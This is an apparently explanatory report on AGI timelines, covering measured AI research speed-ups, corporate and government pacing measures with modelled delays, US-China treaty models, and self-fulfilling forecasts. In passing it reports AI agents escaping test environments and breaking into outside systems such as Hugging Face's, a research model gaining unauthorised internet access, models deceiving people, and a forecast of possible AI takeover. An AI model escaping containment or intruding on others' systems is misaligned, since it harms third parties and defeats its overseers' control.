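| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

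For the last method, they kept only the model's existing simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

After weighing these results, all the forecasters expected SAR in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Forecast dates had been much later at the start of the year. According to METR's *Notes*, a simplified version of the model by Thomas Kwa predicted in February that AI would do 99% of AI research in about 2032.

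The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data, and an error in either would shift several dates at once. Several methods also leave out further acceleration from automation, which could make their dates too late.

The August model gave this result less than a 4% chance, so the model may have been wrong, the 1.7 may be too high, or both. METR itself would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3, only part of which would come from AI. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but could not firmly conclude which assumption had failed.

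### Bottlenecks and narrow progress

Even a strong feedback loop could weaken if research depends on something that AI can't supply quickly. An engineer who once needed two days to write an experiment may now need an hour, but the experiment still has to run. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, more AI labour will eventually add little without more chips to run them. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to measure how well labour and experiments substitute for each other was inconclusive.

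*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, which had unusual access, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is significant, but the details are redacted.

AI may also improve some parts of model training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary burst of faster progress. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that step to zero, the total falls by only half, and further progress depends on improving the other step. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, research can at most double its speed.

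The loop may also improve some abilities more than others. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where researchers can state the goal clearly and grade the result. Many improvements to algorithms are of this kind, so the loop could run quickly while AI improves more slowly at work that is harder to judge. SAR could then arrive well before AI that can do most economically valuable work. Cunningham and colleagues also think it possible that progress on easily checked tasks would eventually spread to the rest.

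How long the speed-up lasts matters as much as its present size. Suppose AGI is four years away at the old pace, and progress is now twice as fast. If the new pace holds, AGI arrives in two years. If the pace doubles again after a year, AGI arrives in a year and a half. If progress returns to the old pace after a year, AGI arrives in three years.

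## Deliberate slowing by companies and governments

If using AI for research brings AGI closer, companies and governments can delay AGI by restricting that use. People in the field use the term *pacing* to mean deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. The delay a measure causes can differ greatly from the wait it imposes. By one set of estimates, postponing a large training run by six weeks delays later milestones by two or three days, while requiring companies to wait two weeks before using each new model in research delays those milestones by two to four weeks.

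### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Parrack writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

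The pauses probably delayed the first AGI less than they delayed OpenAI, since its rivals carried on. *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind was releasing models faster. DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said this was partly because AI was helping to build AI.

Anthropic announced two measures on 30 November. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It also promised, as an experiment, that when it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law requiring a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

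On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. To estimate the delay in months, a forecaster would have to predict how soon those safeguards would be ready.

### How far each measure moves the date

Lifland also used the AI Futures Model to estimate the effects of Anthropic's own measures. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, examined a cap on the share of a company's computing power that it may use to make AI more capable.

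| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | SAR | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| | TED-AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | SAR | About 2 months | Lifland |
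| | TED-AI | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Wait 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Cap capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures come from the same group's modelling as Gould and Bostock's, so the agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

The six-week delay has little effect because the rest of the company's research continues. Staff keep improving algorithms with the models they already have, and new chips keep arriving, so a run that starts in January can use better methods and more computing power than one that started in November. The company goes without a stronger research assistant for a few weeks, and this happens only once. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

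A waiting period applies to every new model. Research continues with the best model that staff are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse, as Gould and Bostock point out. But slower research makes the next model late, and that model has to wait as well. As a hypothetical example, suppose each new model takes six months of work at the starting pace and doubles the pace of research once staff can use it. A two-month wait then has these effects:

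| Model | Finished without a wait | Finished with a wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |
| Second | Month 9 | Month 10 | 1 month |
| Third | Month 10.5 | Month 12.5 | 2 months |
| Fourth | Month 11.25 | Month 14 | 2.75 months |

By the fourth model, the delay is longer than a single wait but much shorter than three waits. It keeps growing because staff have to use the second model to build the fourth while they still can't use the third. The same effect explains why Lifland's delays are about twice as long for TED-AI as for SAR.

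A waiting period would barely slow research if AI contributed little to it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, presents this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would expect the rule to cause little delay. The group suggested a wait of perhaps nine months, much longer than Amodei's.

### Moving computing power out of research

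A cap on research computing power slows progress immediately, whether or not AI is doing much of the research. Larsen and Dean describe an example company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Under the cap, capabilities research gets 19% and serving customers gets 51%. Most of the remainder goes to safety research and monitoring for misuse.

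A year's delay seems plausible based on simple arithmetic. If the pace of research rises with the square root of its computing power, cutting research's share of the company's computing power from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the pace. A milestone that was one year away would then be about two years away. This ignores growth in the company's total computing power. If the total doubled every six months, 15% of it would equal the amount originally used for research after about a year.

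Outsiders would need a way to check that companies obeyed the cap. Larsen and Dean want each company to log and classify every job that runs on its chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Some jobs are hard to classify because the research improves both safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean would apply the cap to any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety.

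According to the AI Futures Project, a fixed cap causes most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak, and a waiting period slows progress more at higher levels of ability. A cap would therefore matter more to a forecast for SAR, and a waiting period to one for TED-AI.

A California bill introduced in December 2026, SB 27, combines both from 1 April 2027, though it does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think it might gain a year or so, "quite optimistically". They support the bill but found several weaknesses that could shorten the delay:

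- It exempts models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model below this limit could probably beat the older, larger models that the waiting period allows, so companies could do their research with small models.
- Developers can choose how to measure their computing power, which lets them report a lower share for research.
- Independent checks of the reported figures start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

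How long a law slowing research could delay AGI also depends on how close AGI is when the law takes effect. Kokotajlo's median for SAR is now May 2027, and the other forecasters' medians are later that year. Halving the pace of research from April 2027 would delay a milestone expected in May 2027 by one month and one expected in April 2029 by two years.

### What offsets a slowdown

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which a leading company stops training more capable models, invites its rivals to do the same, and resumes if they refuse. Such a pause would delay AGI only slightly if rivals refused, but could delay it for a long time if they agreed.

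Research can also move elsewhere. Lifland and colleagues warn that under SB 27, startups could use a large developer's newest models for AI research without waiting, and that developer could then obtain their results. Researchers who want to keep working on capabilities could leave a company that has paused for one that hasn't. Irving's plan would give staff work on alignment and products instead of dismissing them, which might persuade more to stay.

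Careful development may also avoid some delays. Parrack lists incidents from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a steadier pace prevented such incidents and the pauses that follow them, it might slow progress only a little, or not at all. Parrack offers this as a possibility, and the evidence comes from one company in one year.

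Slowing down could also cause a much longer delay than intended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would break that momentum and probably lead to an AI winter, when progress would come only from the slower improvement of chips. This is the same disappointment loop as in the investment models, except that a deliberate decision starts it.

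The objection is stronger against a complete stop than against a cap. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, companies would have more computing power to serve customers, so their revenue might rise at first. They could still lose investors who bought shares because they expected AGI soon.

### Whether China would catch up

The most common objection to slowing down in American debates is that China would take the lead. Parrack replies that the United States leads by only a few months in research but has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. One leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. The United States could therefore use part of its lead to work on safety and security and still match China's pace with a fraction of its own chips. This argument depends on export controls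 continuing to limit China's supply of chips.

An American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American models (distillation) and may steal methods or the models themselves. The AI Futures Project points out that if American companies had weaker models, there would be less to copy. Amodei also thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

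Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time a leading country would have. The model measures ability, *F*, on a scale from 0 for an automated coder to 1 for TED-AI:

speed of the leader = φ(*F*) × √(research compute)

Here φ(*F*) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold between the two milestones because better AI is more useful to researchers. Total computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, with half of that computing power used for research, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

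Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so research resumes at a faster pace. If the leader pauses for 36 months at the start, it reaches TED-AI in month 39.6, a delay of less than 22 months. The same equations imply that a 12-month pause delays TED-AI by about five months.

A rival country follows six months behind, and its progress has two sources:

speed of the follower = its own research + δ × (gap in ability)

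The second term represents copying, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, about 11%. At first, copying provides 81% of the follower's progress. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less to copy, so catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lead.

A leader acting alone can cause a longer delay by slowing down than by stopping. If it stops completely, it has to resume within 12 months to stay ahead. If it cuts research from 50% to 0.85% of its computing power, it reaches TED-AI in month 46.9, just as the follower draws level. But a longer delay can be more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 72% on this very slow path and 29% with a 12-month pause that the leader spends on safety research. The slow path is riskier mainly because the follower takes less care and spends longer near the frontier. These probabilities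 depend on an assumed 75% risk at full speed without a rival, and Gan does not present them as estimates of the real danger.

### How long an agreement could last

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but either could secretly resume. Gan defines the *response window* as the time a country has to respond before such a breach succeeds. If the trailing country cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Because computing power keeps growing, it would need only 8.6 months if it cheated after one year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two, even though the gap in ability would be the same.

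Inspections can deter cheating if they are likely enough to catch it within the window. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race, which is also the result if inspectors catch the cheat in time. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, restraint is at least as good as cheating when:

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*)

This requires *p* to be at least 32%. As the window shrinks, inspectors must work more intensively to keep the chance that high, and the cost rises. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, the difference between mutual restraint and an open race. In Gan's main example, the cost passes this limit when the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

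| Assumption changed | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | The agreement never starts |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that a treaty will delay AGI by its full planned length. If the countries agreed to pause for 36 months but resumed in month 18.9, then under Gan's equations TED-AI would arrive in about month 27, nine months later than without an agreement. If the pause ran its full length, the delay would be almost 22 months.

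Gan's main example may also make the follower too weak to represent China. The follower's own research progresses only as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. If China had a ninth of America's computing power and used it equally well, its own research would run at about a third of the American pace. Gan's agreement lasts until month 8 with a follower slightly weaker than that, and until month 2.5 with one slightly stronger.

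The example assumes that a country loses its position as soon as a rival overtakes it. If all that mattered was reaching TED-AI first, a cheating follower would not win, because the leader would restart after 36 months and still get there first. Gan also holds the growth of computing power fixed. A pause that discouraged investment in chips, or a treaty that limited their production, would lengthen the window.

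### The dispute over how much to slow down

Amodei argues for pacing on the grounds that developers can now make good use of extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that began his campaign in September 2026, he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. He compared studying their risks then to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models show such behaviour, so researchers can study it. He thinks an extra year or two spent on making AI reliably follow human intentions could greatly reduce the danger.

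He nevertheless rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits in fields such as medicine, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise.

Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the year or two he wants. Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14-day wait more harshly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it should stop the car. Even with six more generations of Claude, the waits would total only 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research would continue during each wait.

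The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. Its forecasters think that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. A pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. Under one version, Plan A, the two countries would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, the group would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

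Other supporters of slowing down want much less. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Dean Ball, who signed the open letter by AI company employees. Ball says that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Under that plan, AGI could arrive earlier than if today's pace continued. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead wants a pause with no set end date, lasting until alignment and security are much better.

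Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, which lets opponents attack policies that supporters don't want. He considers a pause a mistake because development might resume in worse circumstances, but he is more open to letting governments adjust the speed of development. The vagueness of the word is also a problem for forecasters, because a politician who promises to pace AI could mean a delay of days or years.

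Some critics object to who is making these decisions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but does not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Amodei's "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays ahead so that its safety practices spread. Staying ahead also pushes other companies to build superintelligence faster, which may offset some of the time gained by Anthropic's restraint.

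Even a successful slowdown would be a mistake, according to wolajacy, who argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of human extinction, and that the present boom may be the best chance anyone will have to build it. Amodei and wolajacy both want superintelligence built, but Amodei expects development to continue through a slowdown, while wolajacy expects a pause to stop it for a very long time.

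## Forecasts that change what they predict

Most arguments for slowing AI development begin with a forecast that AGI is near. If governments act on such an argument, AGI will arrive later than forecast. If investors respond to the same forecast by buying more chips, AGI may arrive sooner.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton defined the term as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. His example was an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money, which makes it collapse.

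In a footnote, Merton described the opposite case, in which people react to a prediction in a way that stops it from coming true. He called this a "suicidal prophecy", and economists now usually call it *self-defeating*.

Under Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy must be false at first. Attracting investment is therefore not enough to make a forecast of AGI by 2030 self-fulfilling, since AGI might have arrived by then anyway. Whether it is self-fulfilling depends on when AGI would have arrived without the forecast, which nobody can observe. Merton warned that false prophets will cite the outcome as proof that they were right from the start.

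A self-defeating forecast can make a forecaster look less skilled than they are. Suppose a forecaster predicts AGI in 2028, governments respond with a treaty, and AGI arrives in 2035. The forecast will look seven years off, even if AGI would have arrived in 2028 without the treaty.

### When a published forecast can still come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who read them may act in ways that make them wrong. According to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the main replies came in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, analysed forecasts of a commodity's price, while Herbert Simon analysed how polls affect elections. They all concluded that, if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast and stays within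 fixed limits, at least one forecast would come true if published, even though people react to it.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, expresses the result as an equation. For AGI it would be:

outcome = *R*(*x*)

Here *x* is the published forecast of when AGI will arrive, in years from now. *R*(*x*) is the number of years until AGI actually arrives, given how people react to the forecast and how their reactions affect AI progress. The forecast is right if *R*(*x*) = *x*.

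Suppose AGI is certain to arrive within 50 years, but publishing a forecast can change when it arrives. AGI cannot arrive earlier than a forecast of 0 years or later than a forecast of 50. If the arrival time changes continuously as the forecast rises from 0 to 50, the two must be equal at some point, and a forecast published at that point will be correct. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to many variables.

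AGI's arrival date has no upper limit if AGI might never arrive. A forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing the probability that AGI arrives by a given year, which lies between 0 and 1.

A correct forecast may exist without being easy to find. Suppose that later forecasts discourage investors, so that every extra year in the forecast delays AGI by six months:

outcome = 4 + 0.5*x*

The correct forecast is 8 years, because 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8. Now suppose instead that governments slow AI more when the forecast is short, so that every extra year in the forecast brings AGI six months closer:

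outcome = 12 − 0.5*x*

The correct forecast is again 8. A forecaster who does not know either formula might start with 20 years, see how people respond, and publish the date that their response implies. If the forecaster repeats this quickly enough that little time passes between revisions, the forecasts are:

| Forecast | Investors react (4 + 0.5*x*) | Governments react (12 − 0.5*x*) |
|---|---|---|
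| First | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 14 | 2 |
| Third | 11 | 11 |
| Fourth | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Fifth | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Sixth | 8.4 | 7.6 |

When investors react, each revision moves the forecast closer to 8 from the same side, while government reactions make the revised forecasts alternate between too late and too early. Both sequences approach 8 because changing the forecast by a year changes the outcome by less than a year. With a stronger reaction, such as 20 − 1.5*x*, the correct forecast is still 8, but a forecast that starts at 9 is revised to 6.5, then 10.25, then 4.6, moving further from 8 each time.

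A forecaster would have to know *R* in advance to publish 8 at the first attempt. Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast, so forecasters may never discover the correct forecast. An AGI forecaster would have to know how investors, companies and governments would each respond to every possible date.

### When no published date is right

Suppose a government slows AI development only if the published forecast is under three years. AGI arrives in six years if the government acts and in two years if it does not.

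The government acts only if the published forecast is under three years. If it acts, AGI arrives in six years, and otherwise AGI arrives in two, so every forecast the forecaster could publish is wrong. The 1954 result does not apply because the outcome jumps from six years to two at the three-year threshold.

A forecast can again be correct if the government responds gradually. Suppose the chance of a slowdown rises steadily from zero when the forecast is four years to 100% when it is two years. If the forecaster publishes a forecast of three years and four months, the chance of a slowdown is one in three, and the average time until AGI arrives is also three years and four months. AGI would still arrive in two years without a slowdown or six years with one, so the forecast would be correct only as an average.

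Perdomo proves that even when outcomes jump, forecasters can randomise their forecasts so that they match outcomes on average. In the example, they could publish three years with 75% probability and a day less than three years with 25% probability. The average outcome would then be three years, but each forecast would be wrong by either one year or about three years. Since AGI will arrive for the first time only once, being right on average would be of little use.

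A simpler solution is to publish two forecasts for when AGI will arrive: two years if the government doesn't slow AI development, and six years if it does. The government's decision then can't make either forecast wrong.

Besides sudden jumps, the data that forecasters use can also be an obstacle. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

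### Why a correct forecast may not be the best one

Sometimes people's reactions to a forecast make more than one forecast correct. Suppose investors will invest heavily in AI if the forecast for AGI is under six years, and AGI will then arrive in four. Otherwise they will invest less and it will arrive in ten. A forecast of either four or ten years would come true if published. Since both would be equally accurate, a forecaster who picked one would in effect be choosing when AGI arrives.

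Computer scientists study similar problems under the name *performative prediction*. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction is *stable* if it is the best one for the outcomes it produces, so the forecaster sees no reason to revise it. An *optimal* prediction has the smallest average error after accounting for its own influence on outcomes.

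Their example of a biased coin shows that a stable forecast may not have the lowest average error. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% adds five percentage points, making the true chance 75%. This forecast is stable because it matches the chance it produces, and its average squared error is 0.188. A forecast of 83% raises the true chance to only about 77%, yet its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183. The forecaster does better by exaggerating because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

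If people scored AGI forecasts purely on accuracy, a forecaster with enough influence would have the same incentive to exaggerate.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that, under certain conditions on how errors are measured, repeated revision leads to a stable prediction if people react weakly enough, as in the investor example. A stable prediction can still be inaccurate, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes a case in which repeated revision settles on the prediction with the largest possible error. Even a stable and accurate prediction can lead to a bad outcome. The rumour about Merton's bank turned out to be accurate, but the depositors would have been better off if nobody had believed it.

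Banks can use data from thousands of loans to learn how their predictions affect borrowers. AGI forecasters have no such record, and can only watch for signs before AGI arrives that their forecasts are having an effect, such as changes in spending or policy.

### Moore's law as an industry schedule

The best historical evidence of a forecast shaping a technology comes from computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He projected the trend ten years ahead, from about 60 components to about 64,000, and the industry followed it more closely than he expected.

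Gordon E. Moore told Scientific American in 1997 that Moore's law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy in one respect. He said companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, "so they put the effort in to make it happen". The industry association drew up plans to do this and tried to get companies to commit resources to them. Intel expected to spend about $2.5 billion on research and development that year, which Moore put at about a tenth of the industry's total.

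The schedule also helped companies coordinate. Intel could make denser chips only if its suppliers developed the necessary materials and machines in time. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and later Intel, this was why Moore and his closest associates promoted the law so heavily. In the interview, Moore said it also helped Japanese chipmakers, who became formidable competitors once they knew where the industry was going.

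It is less certain that the forecast made chips improve faster. Wally Rhines, a former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, attributes the steady pace to a learning curve found in most manufacturing, according to Bits&Chips. On this view, chips improved because companies gained experience making them, and would have improved without Moore's forecast.

Moore also revised the forecast to fit the industry's progress. In 1975, after adding newer data, he changed the expected doubling time from one year to two, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* explains. If shared belief had been enough to set the pace, the doubling time would presumably have stayed at one year. The evidence that Moore's law coordinated investment is therefore stronger than the evidence that it determined the rate of progress.

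### What AGI forecasts have changed so far

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues argue that AGI forecasts can affect when AGI arrives. They think optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and make regulation seem more urgent, which may speed up development. Pessimistic forecasts may slow it by reducing investment or making people complacent. However, urgent regulation could also slow development, so it is uncertain whether an optimistic forecast would speed it up or slow it down.

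They see some benefits in reflexivity, because shared timelines can help people coordinate safety research, infrastructure and regulation. They also warn that because forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks and have similar incentives, they may all make the same mistake, and optimism or pessimism may reinforce itself.

These are plausible mechanisms, but the only example in their discussion of reflexivity is Moore's law. They do not identify an AGI forecast that changed a particular investment or career.

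*AI 2027* is a forecast prompted by other forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and said they wrote the scenario to show what this might look like. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and not recommending the scenario, but they also hoped it would have some influence by starting a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future.

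Axios reports that US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, and Rodriguez and Cox of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, put its readership in the millions. Its effect on policy is much less clear. When an interviewer raised the possibility of a pause, Vance worried that China might not pause as well. His answer shows that the idea had reached the White House, but not that the scenario changed any decision there.

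In the same group's later Plan A, the 2040 date is mainly a goal, though readers could easily mistake it for a forecast. One segment of 80,000 Hours' interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* covers which parts of the plan are recommendations and which are predictions. An interview like this could influence listeners' career choices, but the size of its audience does not show how many people changed jobs.

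Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, date Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown to 12 September 2026. Almost eight weeks later, on 5 November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast. The published report therefore cannot have prompted the essay, although Amodei could already see the company's own data. The open letter from AI company employees was older still. Newspaper readers might have assumed that the finding prompted Amodei's calls, because they learned of both together.

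Mowshowitz describes other reactions to METR's report, including revised expectations from the AI Futures Project, Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano. Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. The report mainly measured progress, so the revisions were responses to progress. But Christiano's call for a pause was a response to a forecast, because it depended on what he expected to happen next.

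Mowshowitz thinks many of the people who changed their minds were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier. If so, the report affected when they changed their minds more than what they eventually believed.

Anthropic delayed its next training run at the end of November, and a California legislator introduced SB 27 in December. The timing alone doesn't show that new forecasts caused either event. Amodei had been campaigning for slower development since September, and bills usually take time to prepare.

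The influence of forecasts on investment is even harder to trace. Companies spend enormous sums because they expect better AI, but the totals do not show whether they relied on published timelines, their own unpublished results or their customers' orders.

### Forecasters who also make the decisions

An AI company's chief executive who predicts when AGI will arrive also helps decide how much computing power the company buys and when it trains new models, so the predicted date is partly a plan. A company that aims to build AGI by 2028 will order chips and hire staff accordingly, which gives it some power to make the prediction come true. An outsider can learn something about the company's intentions from the date, even without trusting the executive's judgement about the technology.

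The date is also partly a pitch, because investors, customers and recruits may prefer a company that seems close to AGI. Moore's forecast had both elements. He said in the interview that he had been "making the pitch" that complex chips would become the cheapest way to buy electronic components. He also said that precision was not important to his argument. The forecast served his employer's interests and still turned out to be accurate.

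A leader's statement that AGI is near is weaker evidence of what the leader believes if leaders who don't believe it would say the same. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a chief executive privately expects AGI within three years. If executives who expect this always announce it, and half of the others announce it anyway, hearing the announcement raises the chance to 46%. If all the others would announce it too, the chance stays at 30%. This calculation covers only what the executive believes, and a sincere executive could still be wrong about when AGI will arrive.

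A commercial motive is a reason to give a statement less weight, but not evidence that AGI is far away. The direction of the bias may also be unclear. When Amodei called for a slowdown, an early date for AGI could have helped Anthropic sell shares, but it also strengthened the case for regulation, which might reduce the company's profits.

Advocates also have an interest in what forecasts say. The AI Futures Project, for example, wants governments to slow AI, and an early forecast makes that more urgent. But if governments act on the forecast, the group may lose credibility when the predicted date passes without AGI. It can reduce this risk by stating that its dates assume no slowdown.

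Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is difficult because AI companies hold much of the relevant data. Sarma and colleagues' own report also depended on these companies, since language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which human researchers then checked and revised.

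### How far forecasts can move the date

Most forecasts probably have little effect. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused them, partly because they can't tell from a probability alone how a particular decision would change it. Moore's law may be a misleading precedent. It became famous because companies organised their work around it, and histories of technology are much less likely to mention forecasts that everyone ignored.

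Competition gives companies reasons to spend whatever the forecasts. A company whose leaders expect AGI in 2040 still has to match its rivals' products this year. If such pressures determined nearly everything, the reaction to forecasts might look like this:

outcome = 7.6 + 0.05*x*

The correct forecast is still 8 years, but even very bad forecasts would barely change when AGI arrives. Publishing a forecast of 20 years would delay it by about seven months, and publishing a forecast of 2 years would bring it forward by less than four months. Forecasters could then treat the date almost as if their forecasts didn't affect it.

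Extra investment also has a limited effect in the formula from Whitfill and colleagues, which leaves out AI's own contribution to research. If a forecast led companies to double their computing power permanently, later milestones would arrive about seven months earlier on the long-run trend, or less than four months earlier on the recent one.

Competition can also strengthen a forecast's influence. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. AI companies that build data centres because they expect their rivals to are trackers, so a forecast that changes what they expect of each other could change what they all do. Merton described a similar process between countries. When two governments believe that war is inevitable, each sees the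 other's defensive preparations as a threat and responds with more of its own, which makes war more likely. American and Chinese beliefs about a race to AGI could become self-fulfilling in the same way.

Forecasts probably matter most when people have to decide long before they can see the results. A company can base next month's computing budget on this month's sales, but it cannot do the same for a power station that will open in 2030. Governments face a similar problem with treaties, which take years to negotiate.

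Governments could also change the date by more than investors could. In Gan's model, an agreement between two countries delays TED-AI by nine to almost 22 months, depending on how long the agreement lasts. On those figures, a forecast that led to such an agreement would change the date more than one that persuaded every AI company to double its computing power.

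## What surveys, trend lines and markets assume about decisions

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on an assumption about people's decisions, even if nobody reads the forecast and it can't change those decisions. The assumption differs depending on whether the forecaster extends a trend line, counts years of failure, surveys experts or reads a market price. Forecasters rarely state this assumption when they give a date.

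### The Lucas critique

In the 1960s, many economists believed that governments could reduce unemployment by letting prices rise faster. They based this on the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which years with low unemployment tended to have high inflation.

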